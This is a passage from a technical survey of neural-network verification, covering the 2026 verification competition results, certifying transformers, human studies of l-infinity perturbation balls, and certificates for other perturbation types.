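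## Competitions and extensions: which networks can be certified

A correct verifier is useful only for networks it can handle in a reasonable time. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, held every year since 2020, provides the broadest evidence of which networks those are. The networks in the competition range from aircraft controllers with 300 units to an image classifier with 138 million weights.

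### How the competition works

A question consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related questions. Ladner and colleagues report that researchers proposed benchmarks from April to June 2026, and that the organisers then ran 13 tools on 3,618 questions. All tools read the same network and property files.

Each team runs its tool on one of three rented cloud machines of equal cost. One has 64 processor cores and no graphics processor, and the other two have fewer cores and a graphics processor. In 2026, 10 of the 13 tools used a graphics processor, including the top eight. The people who propose a benchmark set its time limits, normally so that the whole benchmark takes at most six hours. The average limit per question ranged from 20 seconds for a small sentence classifier to an hour for a network with 1.2 million input values. Tools earn no extra points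 for answering before the limit.

A tool's score on a benchmark is its points as a percentage of the best tool's points, so a benchmark with 18 questions counts as much as one with 1,080. The regular track contains the benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for. In 2026 it had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions, and an extended track had another six benchmarks with 245 questions.

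### The 2026 results

α,β-CROWN won both tracks. In the regular track it scored 2,344.0 out of a possible 2,400 and settled 3,164 questions, or 94%. In the extended track it settled all 245. It lost nearly all of its missing points on two benchmarks. On SoundnessBench, one incorrect result cost it 150 points. On the vision transformers, ACT's 200 reported proofs set the standard for everyone else. Those proofs are doubtful, but leaving them out would not change the first two places.

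Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created this verifier with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. It combines established techniques, such as bound propagation, mixed-integer programming and tuned slopes, with a GPU branch-and-bound solver that they think may be new. Two people with a coding agent can therefore nearly match the field's leading verifier in two months, at least when they can build on its published methods.

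SuperSimple, by Konstantin Kaulen, is a deliberately minimal baseline. It runs a PGD attack, then tries the bound-propagation methods CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits a problem into cases. It settled 1,551 questions, or 46%. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982. So a standard attack is enough to find most of the counterexamples, but most of the proofs needed more than plain bound propagation.

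The comparison exaggerates the gap on ordinary images, because several benchmarks exclude images that CROWN can certify. SuperSimple also solved no instances on eight benchmarks. On one of these, seven other tools solved every instance, so SuperSimple may have failed to run.

### Results by type of network

The table sorts the regular track by architecture. It gives the share of questions settled by the winner, by third-placed PyRAT and by SuperSimple.

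| Networks | Benchmarks | Questions | Weights | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, ReLU | 6 | 1,658 | 100 to 67 million | 98% | 91% | 68% |
| Convolutional or residual, ReLU | 11 | 1,042 | 1,000 to 138 million | 92% | 72% | 30% |
| Other | 7 | 673 | 4,000 to 68 million | 86% | 62% | 17% |

The second row includes benchmarks that mix fully connected and convolutional networks, and an aircraft taxiing controller that the competition's overview describes as partly a vision transformer. The controller is in this row because two tools built for ReLU networks settled all 60 of its questions. "Other" covers vision transformers, an object detector, binarised networks and networks with sigmoid or trigonometric functions.

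The first row includes 1,080 questions about sentence classifiers. Without them, α,β-CROWN's share in that row is 95%. Its share falls only a little from row to row, while the other two tools' shares fall much more. Support for unusual architectures is therefore concentrated in a few tools.

Individual benchmarks vary more than the three groups. These are α,β-CROWN's results on some of them:

| Benchmark | Network | Input values that vary | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
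|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 ReLUs | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | residual, up to 3.8 million weights | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | residual, 3.6 million weights | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGGNet-16 | convolutional, 138 million weights | one pixel to 150,528 values | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image generators | convolutional or transformer, up to 68 million weights | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
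| Power grid | ReLU, sigmoid and trigonometric, up to 680,000 weights | 22 to 402 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Object detection | small version of YOLOv2 | 8,112 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic signs | binarised, up to 1.8 million weights | up to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | up to 76,000 weights | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every question about the largest network in the table but left 39% of the vision transformer questions undecided, although those networks have about 1/1,800 as many weights. Difficulty also depends on which inputs may vary. Some image generators have tens of millions of weights, but only five numbers control the image, so a verifier can split the ranges of those numbers into small pieces. On VGGNet-16, most proofs took α,β-CROWN between 9 and 26 seconds, but three took about 18 minutes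 each.

Small networks can also be hard to certify. A benchmark on the stability of a drone controller uses a network listed with only 275 weights. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 68 of the benchmark's true properties, and no other tool proved any.

The binarised networks are difficult for a different reason. Their units output −1 for a negative input and 1 for a positive one. If a unit's input ranges from $-r$ to $r$, a ReLU's triangle relaxation is at most $r/2$ high, so its error shrinks with $r$. A binarised unit can output −1 or 1 however small $r$ is, so its relaxation has a height of 2. Splitting a unit at zero removes this error, but even one unsplit unit can add a large error to the bound.

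### How the benchmarks select their questions

These percentages describe the competition's questions, not neural networks in general. Proposers have to choose problems that today's tools can at least attempt, and several explain what they simplified:

- For object detection, they replaced the main part of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network and used images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property holds if at least one predicted box still identifies the object.
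- For database indexes, the original system chooses between several networks. The benchmark uses one larger network instead, because tools do not support the switch.
- For the drone controller, a small ReLU network stands in for the equations of flight, so the tools need not handle trigonometric functions.
- For indoor object recognition, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

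Proposers make the questions easier by simplifying the networks, but they also make them harder by filtering the inputs. For the vision transformers, the α,β-CROWN team removed images for which PGD found an adversarial example in 1,000 attempts of 100 steps each, as well as images that a method similar to CROWN could easily certify. Because the 200 remaining questions were selected this way, the 123 proofs do not correspond to a certified accuracy of 61.5%. The CIFAR-100 benchmark also leaves out images that CROWN can certify, but it keeps some with known adversarial examples to catch unsound tools.

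The competition's rules favour prepared tools as well. Participants vote on the regular track, see the benchmarks before they submit, and supply their own settings. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, some with collaborators. This did not always help them, since most of the points they lost were on two of those seven. Someone with a new network and no time for tuning should expect worse results than the scores suggest. Ladner and colleagues list less tuning as an aim for future competitions.

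### ACAS Xu: an application that fits the assumptions

ReLU networks and box-shaped input sets suit ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The benchmark has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers. Each network takes five inputs that describe the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft, and it outputs a score for each of five possible turn advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

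An engineer can state a safety requirement as a range for each input, such as a range of distances and a range of speeds. These ranges form a box whose size comes from the requirement instead of from a convention about which changes are invisible. The requirement also specifies which advisories are acceptable, so nobody has to assume that one example's label holds for every nearby input. With only five inputs, a verifier can split the box as well as the units.

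The benchmark checks four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, for 186 questions in total. When researchers first verified these networks, some questions took days and others never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per question, and α,β-CROWN needed only about two seconds for many of them. The 47 counterexamples are also useful because each identifies a situation in which a network violates its requirement. A proof covers only the network's output for one state at a time. It does not show that the two aircraft stay apart throughout an encounter, which also depends on how they move after each advisory.

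### Convolutions and residual connections

Image classifiers with convolutions and residual connections need no new theory. A convolution is an affine map, and a residual connection adds a block's input to its output:

$$y = x + g(x).$$

If $g$ is piecewise linear, then so is $y$, and splitting on the signs of the ReLUs still gives an exact answer.

The method of bounding matters, however, because $x$ now reaches the output by two routes. Take $y = x + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, with $x$ between −1 and 1. This equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, so its true range is 0 to 1. IBP adds the range of $x$, which is −1 to 1, to the range of the ReLU, which is 0 to 1, and gets −1 to 2. Linear bounds use $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) \ge -x$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) \le -0.5x + 0.5$. Adding $x$ to both gives

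$$0 \;\le\; y \;\le\; 0.5x + 0.5 \;\le\; 1,$$

which is exact. The backward pass achieves this by adding the coefficients from the two routes before it minimises over the box.

The larger CIFAR-100 network in the competition has eight residual blocks and 19 convolutional layers, almost the same as the standard classifier ResNet-18. The α,β-CROWN team trained its CIFAR-100 networks with CROWN bounds, so the results on them are weak evidence about residual networks with ordinary training.

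### Smooth functions and where to split them

Splitting can reduce the error in the relaxation of a smooth function such as the sigmoid, but cannot eliminate it. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) extend branch and bound to such functions in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*. Their method, GenBaB, is now part of α,β-CROWN.

Smooth functions lack the obvious splitting point that a ReLU has at zero. For the sigmoid between 0 and 2, moving the split from the midpoint to 1.1 reduces the largest remaining gap between the curve and a straight line from 0.012 to about 0.009. The best point depends on the function and both ends of the interval, so Shi and colleagues optimise the splitting points in advance and store them in a table for use during verification. GenBaB chooses which unit to split by using existing linear bounds to estimate how much each split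 would help, which takes less computation than recomputing all the bounds for every candidate.

GenBaB also handles calculations that are not ordinary neural networks. In the power-grid benchmark, a ReLU network predicts how to run a grid, and further operations, including squares, sines and cosines, compute how far the prediction violates physical constraints. α,β-CROWN, which uses GenBaB, proved 62 of the 69 properties. Vibecheck proved 60 with a different approach, and PyRAT proved 34.

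### Products inside attention

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, contain an operation called attention. A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image. For each token $i$, attention computes three vectors from the token's current values: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. With $d$ entries in each query and key, the output for token $i$ is

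$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt d}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_t e^{s_{it}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, v_j.$$

The middle step, the softmax, turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A ReLU network only multiplies varying values by fixed weights, but attention also multiplies queries by keys and attention weights $w_{ij}$ by values $v_j$, all of which vary with the input.

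A standard relaxation bounds a product by linear functions. Let $x$ lie between $l_x$ and $u_x$, and $y$ between $l_y$ and $u_y$. Since $x - l_x$, $y - l_y$ and $u_y - y$ are never negative, neither are the products $(x-l_x)(y-l_y)$ and $(x-l_x)(u_y-y)$. Multiplying these out gives

$$l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y \;\le\; xy \;\le\; u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y.$$

Applying the same argument to the other ends of the intervals gives one more lower and one more upper bound. If both variables range from −1 to 1, the two lower bounds are $-x-y-1$ and $x+y-1$. At $x=y=0$ both equal −1, while the product is 0.

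If each factor in a product can move by $r$ in either direction, the error at the centre is $r^2$. The score for a query and a key with 64 entries each sums 64 such products and divides by $\sqrt{64} = 8$, so its error is $8r^2$. This is 0.08 for $r = 0.1$ but 8 for $r = 1$, which the exponential in the softmax turns into a factor of almost 3,000. This growth helps explain why certificates for transformers are easier to obtain for very small perturbations. Splitting the range of one factor in half halves the error in its product, but no finite number of splits removes it.

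*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) introduced the first verifier for transformers. It gave formulas that compute linear bounds for products and quotients with a small, fixed amount of computation, where earlier work had searched for such bounds by gradient descent. The verifier carries bounds forward through the attention layers and uses the tighter backward procedure elsewhere.

Later methods try to lose less in each product. Any weighted average of the two lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so a verifier can tune the weighting for a particular margin, much as α-CROWN tunes slopes. Huang, Wei and colleagues, in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, propose two families of adjustable bounds for the products in attention. A verifier can also keep both lower bounds at once, because the larger of two linear functions is one of them plus a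 ReLU of their difference:

$$\max(-x-y-1,\; x+y-1) = -x-y-1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(2x+2y).$$

This reduces part of the problem to one that ReLU verifiers already handle. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) also uses ReLUs to refine the linear bounds for attention. It describes transformer verification as "at a very early stage".

Treating the two factors as independent also loosens the bounds. In self-attention, queries and keys come from the same tokens. If $x$ and $y$ are the same variable, their product is a square and cannot be negative, but the bounds above still allow −1 at the centre. Zonotopes can retain some of this dependence by representing each value as a centre plus multiples of shared error terms, each between −1 and 1. If $x$ and $y$ both equal the error term $e$, their product is $e^2$, which the verifier can bound between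 0 and 1. *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (2021) adapts zonotopes to l1 and l2 perturbations and to the softmax and products in attention. It reports certified radii 28 times larger on average than those of the best earlier method.

### The transformers in the benchmark

The competition's two vision transformers show what current tools can certify when nearly every input value may change. The α,β-CROWN team, which based its benchmark on GenBaB, deliberately made both networks shallow and narrow.

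| | Trained against attacks | Trained against attacks, with a small IBP loss |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Attention heads | 3 | 3 |
| Image patches | 4 | 16 |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 59.78% | 62.21% |
| Training radius | 2/255 | 1/255 |
| Verification radius | 1/255 | 1/255 |

They also replaced layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation divides the current values by their own standard deviation, so both the numerator and the denominator depend on the input. Batch normalisation uses constants fixed after training, which makes it an affine map that a verifier can handle exactly.

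Even with these changes, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 questions undecided after 100 seconds each, at a radius of one brightness step. At the same radius, it also left some questions undecided about the Challenging Certified Training networks for TinyImageNet, so attention is not the only source of difficulty. But those networks take images with four times as many values as CIFAR-10 images and have far more classes.

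### The distance to large language models

The larger of the two vision transformers has at most 76,000 weights. The smallest GPT-2 model, from 2019, has 124 million, about 1,600 times as many. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion, 2.3 million times as many, and some open models released since then have about a trillion. The vision transformers have two or three layers and process at most 16 image patches, while GPT-3 has 96 layers and can process about 2,000 tokens at once.

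Memory is a direct obstacle. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* explains that standard implementations of bound propagation keep the network's weights and all the coefficients of its linear bounds on one graphics processor. In the smallest GPT-2 model, a text of 1,000 tokens is represented by 768,000 numbers, 768 per token. The fully connected part of one layer has 3,072 hidden units per token, or about 3.1 million in total. A linear bound for each unit in terms of all the input numbers requires about 2.4 trillion coefficients across the layer. In 32-bit arithmetic these take up 9.4 terabytes, roughly 400 times the memory of the larger graphics card in the competition, and this covers only the lower or only the upper bounds of one layer.

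If only one token may change, the same set of bounds needs 9.4 gigabytes, which would fit in memory. Splitting the work across many processors, as the paper proposes, also helps. But neither makes the bounds tighter, and loose bounds after a few layers of attention can be useless regardless of memory.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests a synthetic transformer with four layers, four-token inputs and eight numbers per token. Even in this small network, carrying sets of possible values through the layers in sequence failed in every test with more than one layer. An alternative that linearises the earlier layers only once gave results close to those of random sampling and attacks. However, it estimates the linearisation error from 30 samples and multiplies it by a safety factor of 1.5, so its bounds are not strictly proofs. On GPT-2, the paper bounds the attention in single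 early layers, not the output of the whole model.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, also verify GPT-2 one layer at a time. Researchers who want to understand a language model often train a simpler network to imitate one of its layers. Ladner and Althoff prove upper bounds on how far the imitation can differ from the layer when someone replaces words with synonyms. They collect the values that the changed sentences produce at that layer and prove the bounds for every point in the convex set around them. They do not prove that this set contains everything the preceding layers could produce from the allowed inputs, because verifiers do not yet scale to the full model. The bounds also do not certify that the model's next word stays the same.

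*ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper by the developers of NeuralSAT, is about an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models. Its subtitle begins with "Towards", which suggests that the work is preliminary.

Another approach leaves the language model out of the proof. The competition's sentence classifiers first use a transformer to turn a sentence into a vector. A network with 30 inputs and 128 ReLUs then classifies the vector, for example by whether the sentence asks if the speaker is a robot. For each sentence, the proposers generated rewordings, converted them to vectors and drew the smallest box around them. The tools verify only the small network on this box. A certificate therefore covers the generated rewordings and any others whose vectors fall inside the box, but the vector of a new rewording may fall outside it. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 662 of the 1,080 boxes, though a point in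 a box need not correspond to any sentence.

Better verifiers alone would not produce certificates for most language models, because many of the models' answers are not stable. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym, the model's predicted next word changed in 21% of cases. In those cases, no sound verifier can certify that the prediction stays the same for all synonyms.

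## Human judgements and attacks: whether the ball matches the threat

Ideally, a certificate's ball would contain every change an attacker might make, and only changes that leave the correct answer the same. A verifier cannot check either condition, because both depend on how people see a picture and how they would attack it.

### What the ball contains

For a CIFAR-10 image, the ball of radius 8/255 includes a copy with all 3,072 values changed by eight brightness steps but excludes a copy with a single value changed by nine. The first change has an l2 length of 1.74 and the second 0.035.

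The box extends 8/255 from its centre along every axis, so the largest l2 or l1 ball that fits inside it has a radius of 0.031. An l-infinity certificate at 8/255 therefore guarantees about a sixteenth of the usual l2 radius for CIFAR-10 (0.5) and about 1/380 of the usual l1 radius (12).

The box extends much further in most other directions. A change of l2 length 0.4 in a random direction stays inside the box about 96% of the time, although it is almost 13 times as long as the shortest change that leaves it. The box therefore includes a faint pattern over the whole picture but excludes one bright speck, regardless of how either affects the picture's meaning.

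### Digits that people relabel

MNIST pixel values run from 0 to 1, so at radius 0.5 an attacker can turn every digit into the same uniformly grey image. No network can then be certified correct at that radius for both a 3 and an 8, since it gives the grey image only one label.

Certificates become possible just below that radius. At 0.4, a pure white pixel stays at 0.6 or above and a pure black one at 0.4 or below, so a network that rounds every pixel to black or white would recover the original digit exactly, whatever the attacker did. But people look at the shape as a whole, and an attacker can fade some strokes and sketch in others.

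*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such changes alter what people read. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched the training set for a similar digit of another class, trying small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size. It then altered the original to resemble that digit as closely as the radius allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an editor that enforced the same limit. Forty people each labelled 100 images, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit.

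At radius 0.3, the label changed for 21% of the program's images and 26% of the handmade ones. At radius 0.4, it changed for 37% and 88%. It changed for none of the unaltered images.

The researchers then tested a network trained with CROWN-IBP that had 87% certified accuracy at radius 0.4. On the program's images at that radius, the network gave the original test label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labellers only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with them 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. If 87% of those 50 originals had certificates, as in the full test set, then for at least three quarters of the 50 the certificate guaranteed an answer that people rejected.

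Certified accuracy cannot reveal these errors, because it applies the original label to the whole ball. The MNIST test set does not reveal them either, since its digits are centred, upright and almost purely black and white. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of pixels above 0.5, which predicts the digit 8 fairly well on such data and barely changes under perturbations of up to 0.4, but has little to do with what makes an 8.

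More robust networks also agreed with people less often on the relabelled images. At radius 0.3, an undefended network agreed on 33% of them, and a network trained against l-infinity attacks of that size agreed on none. These percentages come from a few dozen images at most, but networks trained at a range of radii showed the same trend.

### Photographs at 8/255

The usual radius for photographs is much smaller, but some of these balls also contain images that people label differently from the original. Bartoldson and colleagues ran AutoAttack at 8/255 on their CIFAR-10 network, which misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the altered versions of the misclassified images. The team called an image valid if two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By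 this rule, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The remaining invalid images showed no clear object.

This was a small study, and the labellers knew the project. They also misclassified some of the unaltered photographs, so some of the 727 may have been unclear before the attack. But they were about 25% less accurate on the altered versions, which the quality of the originals cannot explain. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that successful attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, also "not infrequently" changed what people saw, but it gives no count.

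Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues found that the closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 54 brightness steps apart. These results are compatible with that finding because the attack creates pictures that are not in the dataset.

AutoAttack searches for images that change the network's answer. A certified ball contains none, so AutoAttack cannot test whether the ball includes images that people would label differently. Researchers would need a search like the one for MNIST, which looks for images that people relabel while the network's answer stays the same. The 727 images therefore do not show how many CIFAR-10 certificates guarantee a wrong answer, but they do suggest a limit on what certified accuracy should reach. If the 39% that misled people really show another class, any network with more than about 97% certified accuracy at 8/255 must be provably wrong on some of them.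 The best certified accuracy at that radius is about 40%, far below this limit.

### Distance and appearance

Two changes of equal l-infinity size can look very different. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) altered 100 CIFAR-10 photographs in two ways, each by an l-infinity distance of 0.1. Both changes were designed to fool a network, but one preserved the picture's structure as well as possible and the other disrupted it. Ninety-nine people each saw either the originals or one of the altered sets. They correctly labelled 91% of the originals, 79% of the pictures with preserved structure and 36% of those with disrupted structure.

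The same thing happened with digits when the limit was on the number of changed pixels. An attack program and a human editor each changed just under 5% of the pixels on average. People read 97% of the program's digits correctly, but only 3% of the editor's.

A distance of 0.1 is about 25 brightness steps, three times the usual radius for CIFAR-10. Sharif and colleagues accept that a lower limit might exclude pictures that mislead people. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against using distance to measure similarity than against using small balls.

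A visible change can leave the label intact, so whether people notice a change is a separate question. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), volunteers trying to identify altered photographs of faces did no better than chance at 4/255 and were right 60.8% of the time at 8/255. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people who were looking for alterations flagged 27.4% of the altered images at a radius of 8 steps and 42% at 16.

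How altered an image looks depends on the pattern of the perturbation as well as its size. In a second test in the same paper, people saw images from four attacks, all at 16 steps, and picked the half that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack but only about 30% from each of two others.

The acceptable radius also depends on the task. For *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six election-security experts examined altered ballot images and chose by majority vote 16/255 as the imperceptible level. *RAID* (2025), a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, does not describe its changes as imperceptible even at 8/255, because an l-infinity limit alone does not measure distortion.

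A better distance is hard to find. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested people on small image changes and advises against pixel norms, but also against several proposed replacements, including structural similarity and distances computed by deep networks. Tramèr and colleagues define an ideal distance as one that places every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. They prove that such a distance would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because a program with one labelled example per class could use it to classify any image by finding the nearest example.

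Certificates require only that nobody would relabel a picture after a change that stays inside the ball. A sufficiently small ball meets this condition for most photographs, although it leaves out many harmless changes.

### Attacks that leave the ball

Rotating or shifting a photograph slightly is one such harmless change. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tried 775 combinations of rotations up to 30 degrees and shifts up to three pixels on each image. The table shows how many images the networks still classified correctly under the worst combination.

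| Network | Unaltered images | Worst rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 99.31% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, trained against l-infinity attacks | 98.65% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 92.62% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against l-infinity attacks | 80.21% | 6.02% |

Training against l-infinity attacks made the MNIST network far more vulnerable to combined rotations and shifts and helped the CIFAR-10 network only slightly. An attacker does not need the weights or many attempts. The worst of ten random combinations reduced the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network trained against l-infinity attacks to 19.38%. On MNIST the weakness is easy to repair, since a network that Engstrom and colleagues trained on rotated and shifted digits kept 95.79% accuracy under the full search.

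Robustness to l-infinity attacks also transfers poorly to other norms. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network against l-infinity attacks at 4/255. It kept 71.0% accuracy under those attacks but 16.4% under l1 attacks of size 7.8. A network with ordinary training kept none under either, so there was some transfer. On MNIST there was almost no transfer, since a network trained at radius 0.3 kept 91.1% accuracy under l-infinity attacks but 12.1% under l1 attacks and 11.3% under l2 attacks, compared with 12.4% and 8.5% for ordinary training.

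At first, the MNIST network seemed much more robust than this. Under l2 attacks with PGD it kept 78.1% accuracy, but an attack that uses only the network's answers, without gradients, reduced this to 14.0%. Tramèr and Boneh traced the difference to the first layer, where the units with large weights compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\alpha\,(x - 0.3)\big) \quad\text{or}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\alpha\,(x - 0.7)\big)$$

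for some positive $\alpha$. A black pixel has the value 0, and an l-infinity attack of size 0.3 cannot raise it far enough to switch either unit on. An l1 or l2 attack can raise a few pixels past the threshold, but these units have zero gradient at a black pixel, so PGD gets no indication of which pixels to raise.

In some problems, no classifier can resist both l-infinity and l1 attacks. Suppose one input value is a strong clue to the class and many others are weak clues. An l-infinity attack can reverse all the weak clues at once, because each needs only a tiny change, but not the strong one. An l1 attack can put all of its allowed change into the strong clue and reverse it. For a two-class problem like this, Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier averages more than 50% accuracy across the two attacks, which is the accuracy of always giving the same answer.

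The conflict was much milder on real photographs. Their CIFAR-10 network trained against both attacks kept 61.1% accuracy when the attacker could choose the more effective attack for each image. They estimate that it could have reached 66.2% without any conflict.

Wider tests give similar results. Tramèr and Boneh report that *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) shows that ImageNet networks trained on one type of change do not resist the others. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues found that existing defences offered little protection against attacks absent from their training. *Adversarial examples and where to find them*, however, describes l-infinity training as surprisingly effective at improving robustness in other norms. These findings are compatible, because an increase from zero to 16.4% is a real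 improvement even though the network still fails on most images.

The networks in these experiments were trained against attacks but not certified. A certificate would have ruled out failures inside the l-infinity ball, but most of the attacks in the experiments go far outside it.

### Certificates on altered images

An attacker can also try to obtain a certificate for a wrong answer. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, look for a change $\delta$ that maximises

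$$L(x+\delta) - \lambda_c\, C(\delta) - \lambda_{tv}\, TV(\delta) - \lambda_s\, D(\delta).$$

The term $L$ rewards wrong answers that come with strong certificates. The other three terms, weighted by the $\lambda$ values, penalise overall shifts in colour, abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and unequal changes to red, green and blue. The resulting perturbation resembles a soft shadow over the picture. It can be much larger than the certified radius without looking unnatural, although the paper supports this with example pictures rather than a study of human viewers.

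The attack on networks trained with CROWN-IBP uses the same interval bounds that produce their certificates. The table gives average results on CIFAR-10.

| Radius | Networks | Unaltered images: correct and certified | Altered images: wrong and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 9 small | 42.5% | 46.1% |
| 2/255 | 8 large | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| 8/255 | 9 small | 27.9% | 33.1% |
| 8/255 | 8 large | 28.8% | 32.7% |

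Altered images thus received certificates for wrong answers more often than unaltered images received them for correct ones. (The paper's text gives roughly 15% for the altered images at 2/255, which contradicts its own table.) However, the count includes images that the network misclassified even before they were altered. At 8/255, networks of this kind misclassify about half of unaltered images, so the attack may account for only part of the last column.

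Results against randomized smoothing were mixed. At a noise level of 0.5, altered CIFAR-10 images had a larger average certified l2 radius than unaltered ones (0.65 against 0.47), but altered ImageNet images had a smaller one (0.38 against 0.61).

These certificates are all correct, as Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge. A certificate around an altered image covers the original only if the change was within the certified radius, and this attack makes larger changes. It can therefore fool a system that treats certified inputs as authentic or correctly labelled.

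*Et Tu Certifications* (2023) makes the same point and also uses certificates to improve attacks. An attacker can use a certificate to rule out regions that contain no adversarial examples. The paper's attack found the smallest adversarial examples 74% more often than comparable attacks, and its median perturbation was more than 10% smaller.

### The case for the ball

The best argument for the l-infinity ball is that it sets a minimum requirement. An image classifier should not change its answer because of differences nobody can see. The human studies support this requirement at 2/255 and 4/255. At 8/255 they support it for most images, since AutoAttack made only about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set invalid, though a search for perturbations that change human judgements might find more. They do not support it for MNIST at 0.4, where hand editing changed the label of most digits.

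If l-infinity robustness is a minimum requirement, training for it should not make networks worse in other ways. The evidence on this is mixed. Such training made MNIST networks more vulnerable to rotations combined with shifts and less likely to agree with people. It made CIFAR-10 networks somewhat more robust to those combinations and to l1 attacks, but less accurate on unaltered images.

A program can check whether an image lies inside the ball by comparing numbers, whereas the MNIST study needed 40 people to judge a few hundred images. Because the ball is defined exactly, a proof can also cover every image in it. Sound certificates for the l2 ball would have prevented the false impression of robustness that the MNIST network gave when attacked with PGD.

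Gilmer and colleagues accepted a third argument, that small balls are a reasonable place to develop methods. The argument is more convincing for verifiers than for the networks they certify. Bound propagation and branch and bound work regardless of what a box of inputs represents. In ACAS Xu, for example, the box comes from the safety requirement. A trained network's robustness carries over much less well to other kinds of perturbation. A classifier certified against small changes in pixel values needs a new proof for rotations, and the experiments above suggest that it will usually need new training too.

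## Certificates for other perturbations and for whole input regions

Rotations, patches and changes of camera position can take an image far outside its l-infinity ball, so each needs its own certificate. Most of the bounding methods still apply. The new difficulty is finding a set that contains all the possible changes and little else, and that a verifier can handle.

### Several norms at once

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$*, showed that for some classifiers two proofs are enough to establish robustness to l1, l2 and l-infinity perturbations, even though none of the three balls contains another at the usual radii.

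Their argument starts with a classifier that has no ReLUs. Its margin is an affine function, so the inputs with a positive margin form a half-space (all the points on one side of a flat boundary). If the half-space contains both the l1 ball and the l-infinity ball, it also contains every line segment between a point in one and a point in the other. These segments fill the convex hull of the two balls, which is larger than their union.

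With two inputs, an l-infinity ball of radius 1 and an l1 ball of radius 1.5 form a square with the tips of a diamond sticking out of its sides. The outline has a notch at $(1, 0.5)$, so the largest disc that fits inside has a radius of about 1.12. The hull fills in the notches, and a disc of radius 1.34 fits inside it. For any number of inputs, the largest l2 ball in the hull has radius

$$\frac{\varepsilon_1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty - \alpha + \alpha^2}} \;\approx\; \sqrt{\varepsilon_1\,\varepsilon_\infty},$$

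where $\alpha$ is the fractional part of $\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty$. At the usual CIFAR-10 radii of 12 and 8/255, this is about 0.61, more than the usual l2 radius of 0.5. The two balls without the hull contain an l2 ball of only 0.22.

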